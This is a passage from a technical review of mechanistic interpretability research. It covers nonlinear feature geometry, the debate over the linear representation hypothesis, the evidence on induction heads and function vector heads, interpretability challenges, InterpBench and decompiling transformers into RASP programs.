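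Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, because a straight line can pick up the overall trend along the curve.

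When Gurnee and colleagues removed these six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions changed little. They also changed whether the model started a new line before "aluminum" by replacing the position on the curve with the average position for another count.

They also explain that one dimension would not be enough, because an attention head compares the current count i with the line width k through a dot product. If each were a length along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k. For a width of 50, the score would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end. It would also be the same for 50 characters in a line of width 50 as for 25 characters in a line of width 100.

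On a circle, the head can rotate one of the two points before comparing them. If each extra character adds an angle w and the head rotates the count by e characters, the score is

cos(w(k − i − e))

With e = 5, this is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same. In the residual stream, the vectors for the count and the width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity rises to almost 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width.

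A single head of this kind is not very precise. One gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads used different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguished the values. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. In real text, a boundary fitted to the average activations ranked a position with a line break above a position without one 91% of the time.

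This is one of the clearest cases in which the geometry of a feature helps explain the algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues' first attempts at probing and patching made little progress because they had chosen quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They succeeded after using a sparse dictionary to see which features affected one another. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is much harder for concepts with no obvious numerical scale.

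### Concentric codes in recurrent networks

Circles and curves still lie in small linear subspaces. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a less linear representation in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks, not transformers. A GRU keeps all its information in a single vector, the hidden state.

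Csordás and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. They expected the networks to store each position in its own subspace, and the largest ones did. The smallest used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by scale.

Decimal digits work in a similar way. To store the sequence 3, 1, 4 in a single number, one can write

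3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 3.14

A number's leading digit is easy to read, but one has to subtract it before reading the second, because no fixed linear function of the number returns its second digit. The GRU likewise outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that symbol as its next input, and removes it from the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

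They tested three kinds of intervention that should replace one symbol with another. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly.

| Size of hidden state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
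| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion intervention also works in the large networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion. The evidence comes from the small networks, where the linear interventions fail. Csordás and colleagues checked that the linear method could succeed in networks of this size, and it did when they trained small networks that did not receive their own outputs back, so they could not peel off the layers.

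The onion representation makes sense for a small network, because storing 30 symbols in nine positions with separate directions would take 270 directions in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions. But it only suits tasks that need the symbols in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could use similar representations, but they did not test this.

### What the counterexamples refute

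None of these cases contradicts the weak hypothesis. They count against the strong one, but how much depends on what "linear" means.

The weekday circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature lies along one direction. But the circle could also be treated as two features, a cosine and a sine, each with its own direction. The definition of irreducibility is meant to rule this out, but it concerns only the statistics of the activations, not how the model uses them. Engels and colleagues leave open whether models use the circles in a way that requires more than separate directions. The curve for character counts is a stronger counterexample because comparing the count with the line width requires at least two dimensions.

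Engels and colleagues still describe their circles as linear in a broader sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Chris Olah defended a broader reading in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed up two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other, which he considers much more important, is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. This requires two properties:

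- Composition as addition: the activation for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature's vector longer makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning.

A circle can have both properties. The vector for Tuesday can vary in length and still represent Tuesday, as long as its angle stays the same. GPT-2's circles seem to fit this description, since their main direction of variation is intensity and their overall shape is closer to a cone. Probing and steering still make sense, because each point on the circle defines its own direction.

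The onion representation in small GRUs is a counterexample even to Olah's reading, if that reading is meant to cover all neural networks. The onion is a sum of vectors, but changing the length of a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a different position in the sequence instead of making it stronger. The circles, helices and curves in transformers do not contradict his reading. Lee and colleagues list other nonlinear representations in language models, including a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, but a spiral may also be compatible with addition and scaling.

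Lewis Smith objected to the broader reading in a reply to a comment on his post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, on the grounds that researchers can widen the hypothesis whenever a counterexample appears. He took a feature to be a direction with a specific function, so a mechanism that is hard to describe in those terms would be evidence against the hypothesis. He thought one could probably rescue it by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he called "a common move".

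Olah's two properties answer part of this objection, because a representation can fail to have them, as the onion does. It is much easier for a feature to lie in some linear subspace. The average activations for the seven days fit into six dimensions whatever the model does, just as any two points lie on a line. Finding them in two dimensions is informative, and so is finding that 150 character counts lie mostly in six. If the hypothesis allows several dimensions, we therefore have to specify how many, or almost any feature with only a few values will satisfy it.

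## Induction heads

Language models often have to repeat something from earlier in a text. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, "Dursley" is a good prediction. An induction head is an attention head that predicts B when the current token is A and A B occurred earlier. This rule applies to any tokens A and B, including random, unrelated ones.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLP layers and worked out from the weights how the heads operate. Other researchers have since tested whether this explanation is right and how much of a language model's behaviour it accounts for.

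### The circuit on a sequence of five tokens

The sequence C A B C A should continue with B. To predict B, the last position has to attend to position 3. A single attention head can't find position 3 by matching tokens, because it compares the A at the last position only with the token at each other position, and the token B doesn't show that an A came before it. An earlier layer has to add that information.

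Suppose the residual stream at each position has nine dimensions, split into three blocks of three. The first block encodes the token at that position, with A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The other two blocks start at zero.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token into the second block.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
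|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block (this token) | C | A | B | C | A |
| Second block (previous token) | none | C | A | B | C |

The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at position 5 reads the first block, which holds A, and its keys read the second block at every position. Only position 3 has an A in its second block. If the head gives a match a score of 5 and every other position 0, softmax puts 97% of the attention on position 3 and 0.7% on each of the other four.

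The head's value and output matrices then copy the first block from the attended positions into the third block at position 5, giving about (0.01, 0.97, 0.01). The unembedding reads the third block, so B gets the highest logit.

All the reading and writing here is linear. "This token is B" and "the previous token was A" are linear features in separate subspaces, so the induction head can read one without the other. If its keys didn't distinguish the current token from the previous one, the head would also attend to position 2, where the token itself is A. But the comparison between query and key is not linear, because the head multiplies them together and applies softmax.

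In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report evidence that GPT-2 also implements this rule with a different circuit. In this circuit, the first head attends from the last A to the earlier A and copies its position, 2, into the residual stream at position 5. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 3. This requires the residual stream to contain positions, which it does in GPT-2 but not in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained themselves. Both circuits predict B, but the linear feature that the first head passes to the second is a position in this circuit and a previous token in the other.

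### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads matter in large models, where they could not analyse the weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit. This definition fits any circuit that produces the behaviour.

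"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning, which is how much earlier text improves a model's predictions, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th.

In-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such change.

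Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. In the five-token example, the key at position 3 can now contain A's key, so a single head can do induction. One-layer models with these mixed keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

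The most direct evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablation. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper includes no ablations of its largest models.

Researchers looked for heads that met the definition of an induction head and also did something more abstract. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random tokens also attended to the matching word when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another head matched patterns, so after "January bird" it attended mostly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

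Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They are responsible for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

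They also pointed out that the mechanism could change later in training without changing their measure, and that larger models might form other combinations of heads at the same time as induction heads.

### Testing the circuit by replacing activations

None of this tested the circuit in detail. Removing a head shows that it matters, but not that it gets its query from the current token and its keys from a previous-token head. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method for testing such claims.

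Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations in ways that the hypothesis implies should make no difference. Suppose a researcher believes that a network given three numbers checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. For the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace the activation that represents the first check with its value for (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researcher can also replace any activation that supposedly plays no part with its value for a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once and measures the loss, which should stay about the same if the hypothesis is right.

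The replacement activations come from real but unrelated text, so they have all their usual properties except a connection to the correct answer. This avoids the artificial states that other kinds of ablation can cause.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer model without MLP layers. Each layer has eight heads, including one clear previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The model was tested on web text, at tokens after which induction is often useful. Its loss was 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The results below give the share of this 0.053 increase that each hypothesis recovers. For example, a hypothesis that recovers 35% leaves the loss at about 0.194.

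In the textbook circuit, the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and their keys come from the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
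| 2. Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run four first-layer heads without any replacements | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Simplify three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement was necessary because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token. This predictably changes how the residual stream represents the token, and the induction heads rely on both the changed representation and the original embedding.

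The second refinement lets the induction heads match more than one token. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, the "D" before it also matches, which makes "ley" a safer prediction.

The third refinement recovers the most, but it explains little about the four heads it leaves intact. Three of them tend to attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, copies of a token have the same embedding, so attending to them has almost the same effect as attending to the current token alone. The fourth refinement treats these three heads as if they attended only to the current token. It recovers slightly less than the third but explains more.

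The last refinement accounts for cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. For example, in "I've" with a curly apostrophe, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers listed some characters and words at which the head behaves unusually, and replaced its attention pattern only with patterns from text in the same category.

### How wrong the simple hypothesis was

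Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that the results showed induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The 35% figure supports his claim, but it combines two kinds of error.

The largest improvement, from 35% to 62%, came from letting the same information reach the induction heads by additional routes. The queries still depended on the current token and the keys on the previous one. The textbook circuit therefore described the rule correctly, but not which components carry the information. The fourth refinement also changes which components carry the information and leaves the rule the same. Matching on three tokens does change the rule, because the model no longer treats every earlier A the same way.

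The idealisation was also already known. When the researchers described the experiment to some of Olsson's co-authors and asked them to guess the result, their guesses were roughly right.

The percentages can be negative or exceed 100%, so they are not literally shares of an explanation. They are also lower when the test includes all tokens. Redwood Research warns that an incomplete hypothesis can score too well. For example, some models contain components that suppress a rule where it doesn't apply. On text where the rule does apply, those components only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that omits them can seem to explain more than it does. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. One member of the team later admitted to being confused about how to interpret the numbers.

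Even so, the experiment did not show that the textbook account was nearly complete, though it could have. Shlegeris no longer expects researchers to find very faithful explanations of non-toy models, and the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

### Similar loss, different copying rules

A small experiment shows how two models can learn to copy in different ways. A researcher trained transformers with one or two attention layers and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters on sequences of 24 letters. Each sequence repeated a random six-letter block, such as ABCDEF, four times. The one-layer model used the mixed keys described above, so both models could in principle do induction. Their losses were similar, at 1.24 for the one-layer model and 1.40 for the two-layer.

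A model can also solve this task without induction. Every block has six letters, so the next letter is always the one five places before the current letter, and the model can copy it without matching anything. The researcher concluded from the weights and attention patterns that the one-layer model mostly did this. The two-layer model seemed to look for the first occurrence of the current letter and copy the letter after it, although the researcher was less confident about this.

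The two rules predict different continuations of a sequence that starts with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. A model that copies from five places back should continue with the second block, while one that copies from the first occurrence should favour the first block. The table shows each model's loss on the last 12 letters for both continuations.

| Continuation | One layer with mixed keys | Two layers |
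|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Each model assigned a higher probability to the predicted continuation. The difference was very large for the two-layer model but slight for the one-layer model, so the one-layer model probably did not follow its rule strictly.

Reading the weights also revealed a weakness on the original task. Both models had learned almost never to repeat a letter immediately, because a random block seldom contains a double letter. On sequences such as AABBCC, which occasionally occur in the training distribution, the loss rose to 2.31 in both models.

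This was one informal experiment with very small models, and a two-layer model has a different architecture from a one-layer model with mixed keys. But the experiment illustrates why the definition of an induction head uses random sequences. If the researcher had tested the models only on six-letter blocks, both would have seemed to do induction.

### Which heads drive in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean that later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones. More often, it means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and the model has to do the same for a new word.

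The measure that Olsson and colleagues used gave about the same result for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. These models are unlikely to be equally good at learning a task from examples, so there was already reason to think the measure might not track that ability.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector represents a task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers extract it by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task. In most of the models, adding the vector to the activations restored most of the accuracy on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. This is further evidence for the weak linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't explain how the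 model performs the task.

To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts. The more this helped the model answer correctly, the higher the head's function vector score. They gave each head an induction score based on how much it attended, in repeated random sequences, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

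The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function vector score, and in seven of the models no head was on both lists. But the scores were related, and in most models the function vector heads had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads. This made earlier ablations hard to interpret, because removing induction heads also removed some of the function vector mechanism. So when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, they left the top function vector heads in place, and vice versa.

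| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Benefit from earlier text (50th against 500th token) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, keeping top function vector heads | In models above 1 billion parameters, falls about as much as with random heads | Larger effect |
| Function vector heads, keeping top induction heads | Falls substantially | Smaller effect |

The last column covers models with more than 345 million parameters, where the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning.

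The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads by their attention patterns, so one would expect function vector heads to matter more on such tasks. They reduced this problem by using different tasks for selection and evaluation. The difference in selection methods also doesn't explain why most induction heads mattered no more than random ones. The result is good evidence against the claim that induction heads drive most few-shot learning in larger models, but it does little to weaken the original finding about later tokens.

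How the heads develop during training is less clear. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which then fell, but no induction head started out as a function vector head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function vector mechanism. These heads may instead do several things at once, with their induction scores falling as they take on more functions. One could test the first explanation by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear, but Yin and Steinhardt have not tried this.

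### Copying tokens and copying words

The textbook rule copies one token at a time. This doesn't suit tasks such as translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

Feucht and colleagues looked for these heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their examples is "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat the word, an ordinary induction head should help it predict "w". They patched each head's output at this point into a prompt without the earlier "waxwing", and measured whether the model became more likely to predict "ax" one step later. A head that has this effect must carry information about more than the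 next token. The effect was at least three times weaker when they used random tokens instead of words, so the heads do not simply copy several tokens at once.

The heads that did best on this test attend to different tokens from ordinary induction heads. When Llama 2 7B is about to repeat "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to "window", the first token of the earlier copy, while its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token, where models tend to store a word's meaning.

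To find out what each kind of head does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of words and the beginning of a second list, which repeated the first, translated it, or gave synonyms or antonyms of its words. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
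| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them in both ways. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. With the same ablation, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for Pythia were less clear, and in Llama 2 the separation was weaker for single-token words.

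Concept induction heads also seem to represent meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads while Llama 2 was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they did the same with function vector heads, the model kept the original word but changed the output language. Concept induction heads therefore appear to carry the word, while function vector heads carry the task. The separation is not complete, since the top concept induction head in both Llama models was also the top function vector head.

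This result partly confirms an earlier suggestion by Olsson and colleagues that the same heads could copy random tokens literally and match more abstract features. Feucht and colleagues found that models do copy at a more abstract level, but mostly with different heads. There were signs of this in the older data, where the literal copying head scored 0.89 for copying and the translation head scored only 0.20.

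### What stands of the textbook circuit

The basic account of induction heads is well supported. In small attention-only models, an early head marks each position with the token before it, and a later head finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. This circuit needs two layers, and one-layer models acquired in-context learning only when Olsson and colleagues built information about the previous token into their keys. The copying step is also close to the standard description, since 90% of the loss difference could still be recovered when the values came from the embeddings alone.

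Having one previous-token head supply the keys and the raw embedding supply the query is an idealisation. In the model that the causal scrubbing researchers studied, several first-layer heads contributed to the match, which took more than one token into account. GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour by using token positions instead. There is good evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but few-shot learning in larger models depends more on function vector heads.

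Linear features made this circuit easier to find than the addition circuits, because attention reads and writes them with matrices that researchers can inspect directly. But the match between query and key depends on everything the earlier layer wrote into the residual stream. The explanation that this layer stores the previous token there and the induction head reads it recovered only 79% of the loss difference for the keys, and it did not cover the queries.

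## Small models whose rule or circuit was known in advance

Researchers can check whether their explanation of a trained network predicts its behaviour, but they usually have no known correct explanation to compare it with. Several groups have therefore studied small networks for which someone already knew part of the correct explanation, such as the rule behind the training labels or the circuit inside the network.

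### A secret labelling rule

*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reviews two challenges that Stephen Casper set in February 2023. He published two small trained networks and asked others to find the programs he had used to label their training data. Casper thought interpretability researchers mostly picked models and tasks that suited their methods, and he wanted a test in which they could not choose the model or task.

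The first network was a convolutional network that sorted handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two classes. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found its rule: an image belonged to class 1 if it was either very similar to or very different from one particular image, and to class 0 otherwise. The network's second-to-last layer contained detectors for that particular image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and causal scrubbing supported this explanation. Casper considered this a clear success for interpretability, but he had published the image as a hint. One person used the hint to find the rule by trying out inputs, without looking inside the network.

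The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers (x, y) into two classes. Casper's program starts with a score of 0 and changes it in four steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. If y < 133 − x and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For (9, 16), the first two steps give a score of 1. Since 9^1.5 = 27 leaves a remainder of 3, the third step subtracts 2, which brings the score to −1. The fourth step therefore does not apply, and the label is 0. For (16, 16), the first two steps also give 1, but 16^1.5 = 64 leaves no remainder, so the score falls to −4. The fourth step raises it to 1.5, and the label is 1.

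Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the transformer computes its labels but did not recover this program. They found that the embeddings do almost all the computation, the MLP layer applies a simple function, and attention contributes very little. They argued that finding the program from the network would be intractable because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted their explanation without the program and declared the challenge solved, with reservations. Several other people who tried one or both challenges had told him they were stuck.

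Even if a network had labelled every pair correctly, one could at best have found an equivalent program, not the exact one. The score is always a whole number before the fourth step, so adding 5 instead of 5.5 would not change any pair's label.

### Interpolation in place of an algorithm

Casper concluded that the transformer labels a pair by interpolating from nearby examples and has no coherent internal algorithm. In his view, work on hand-picked tasks has encouraged the idea that networks learn programs. If networks mostly interpolate, researchers should not expect to find anything like the modular addition algorithm in them. He therefore expected very limited progress towards thorough explanations of larger models. He also doubted that people could learn much about a subject by studying a network trained on it.

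The transformer's mistakes partly support his reading. They occurred only near curved boundaries between the two classes, where neighbouring pairs have different labels and interpolation is least reliable. But the network also learned the third step very well, and the remainders in that step follow no smooth pattern. For x from 1 to 9, they are 1, 2, 5, 0, 3, 6, 2, 6 and 3, so the remainder for x = 4 doesn't help predict the one for x = 5, and interpolation could work only between pairs with the same x.

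Casper considers this difference between the curved boundaries and the third step unexplained. One possible explanation is that the embedding gives every number its own vector, so the network can store a suitable value for each x without using a formula. This would also fit the finding that the embeddings do most of the computation. Looking up values for x and y and then combining them is a simple algorithm, but it differs from the one Casper wrote.

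One network with a deliberately awkward rule also can't show how common interpolation is. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained a network that learned a general method for modular addition.

A commenter on Casper's post defended toy problems in general, arguing that they take few resources to work on and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time and try out immature methods. Casper replied that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and methods that do not scale had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

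Small networks can be hard to explain even when nobody designed the rule to be difficult. In January 2024, Anthropic published a short note on its attempts to understand networks that recognise MNIST digits. These networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. A network with no hidden layer is fairly easy to explain, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons already seemed inscrutable. The team had expected these networks to be easier to study than language models, but found them so hard to understand that it switched to language models.

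The team did find directions that looked interpretable. Most digits had several, each for a slightly different way of drawing the digit, and each raised that digit's logit. This suggests that the networks compare an image with many templates. The team saw no features for parts of digits, such as lines and loops, though they had thought they might.

It was unclear whether these templates were features the networks use or just clusters of similar images. The team had hoped that the error in reconstructing the activations would level off at some number of features, which would have suggested a natural set, but it didn't. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as images or many active features per image. Since there is no standard rule for recognising a handwritten digit, the team also had nothing to check the templates against. Casper's image network used the same kind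 of images, but its rule was simple and he could confirm the answer.

### Building a known circuit into a network

Knowing how he had labelled the data did not tell Casper how the transformer worked. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, solves this problem by converting a program into the transformer's weights, so the circuit is known exactly. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

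Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, it has no superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A method that works on compiled networks might therefore fail on trained ones.

Gupta and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train networks that contain a chosen circuit. Their collection, InterpBench, has 86 transformers, 85 of which follow RASP programs for tasks such as removing consecutive duplicates from a list or calculating what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". The last follows a simplified version of a circuit other researchers found in GPT-2 for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

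Before training, they assign each step of the program to a component of the network. The training loss then has three parts. In the invented number model from the first section, which names the larger of two numbers, they would work as follows:

1. **Behaviour.** Run the network on "3 8 =". It should answer 8.
2. **Interchange.** Run it on "3 8 =" again, but replace the output of the head assigned to the first number with its output for "9 5 =". Make the same change in the program, which now compares 9 with 8. The network should also answer 9.
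3. **Strictness.** Run it on "3 8 =", but replace the output of a component that has no role in the program with its output for "9 5 =". The answer should still be 8.

The first two parts come from an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues added the third because a network can satisfy the first two while unassigned components still affect its answers, which they confirmed happens in practice. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until the networks passed every interchange and strictness test on the validation data.

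The resulting networks are much closer to ordinary ones than Tracr's are. The second row of the table shows how closely the accuracy followed that of an ordinary network when the components that a circuit discovery method rejected were removed, at varying levels of strictness.

| Comparison with an ordinarily trained network | Tracr | InterpBench method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weight distributions (KL divergence, one task) | 6.87 | 0.16 |
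| Correlation of accuracy after removing components (average of five tasks) | 0.57 | 0.80 |

But we know these circuits less exactly than those in compiled networks. The strictness test changed only one unassigned component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the unassigned components at once with their averages, the 14 networks that classify their inputs kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Of the two networks that output a quantity, one was within 0.05 of the right value about half the time. The other was never that close, but 84% of its outputs were within 0.25.

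The drop doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong, because ablating so many components at once can give misleading results. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely right. When training 69 networks they added later, they changed several unassigned components at once so that these components could not learn to stand in for one another.

### How well circuit discovery methods did

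Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that has little effect.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible. A second version masks connections instead.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A second version uses integrated gradients, which make the estimates more reliable.

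They scored each method by how well it separated the connections in the circuit from the rest, across all thresholds for including a connection. ACDC did best overall. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from each other method, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
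|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Only the first two differences are large. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, could not clearly show whether ACDC or subnetwork probing performed better. Such circuits may be wrong or incomplete. In GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published circuit for the name task affect the output more than some components inside it, so a method would lose points for correctly identifying those outside components.

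Part of ACDC's lead may come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every test succeeded, and small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. ACDC usually did at least as well on the compiled Tracr networks as on the trained ones, so results on compiled networks may be too optimistic.

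Even a perfect score would show only which components belong to the circuit, not what they compute. For example, the Clock and the Pizza use the same components, so one could not tell them apart from a map of the connections at this level.

### Turning a trained transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do the reverse of what Tracr does. They start with an ordinarily trained transformer and try to extract a short program in their own version of RASP. The method has four steps:

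1. **Rewrite the network as a program.** Every route that information can take through the attention heads becomes a separate variable. For example, the tokens that a head copies and the positions it copies are two variables, although the network adds both into the same residual stream. The weights become tables that relate tokens or positions to one another.
2. **Prune the program.** Remove as many lines as possible while keeping the output the same.
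3. **Simplify the MLP layers.** Replace each with a standard function where possible, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a list.
4. **Simplify the tables.** Replace each with a standard pattern where possible, such as "attend to the previous position".

The first step is exact only if a fixed linear map can replace the rescaling that the network applies before each layer. This step also produces programs with too many lines to read. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a list, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became a program of more than 16 million lines. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that average the tokens and output the most common one.

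The rewriting also shows that the residual stream is a sum of these variables, each multiplied by a fixed matrix. This is a kind of linear storage, but it follows from the architecture and holds even if the network has no short program, so it can't show whether the network has learned a simple algorithm.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, they must make the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

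One program came from a one-layer network that sorts lists of different numbers. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Compare the latest token with all the numbers so far, and give the most weight to those just above it.
2. Average the tokens with these weights.
3. Keep only the entry with the most weight. If no entry stands out, choose the end marker.
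4. Output the result.

| Latest token | Where the weight goes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | the smallest number, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | mostly 9 | 9 |
| 9 | mostly 10 | 10 |
| 10 | mostly 15 | 15 |
| 15 | spread out, as no number is larger | end marker |

The network looks for the next larger number each time instead of rearranging the list. No standard function fitted the third step, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from its output on sample inputs. They also extracted the induction circuit from a network that copies lists that have no repeated items.

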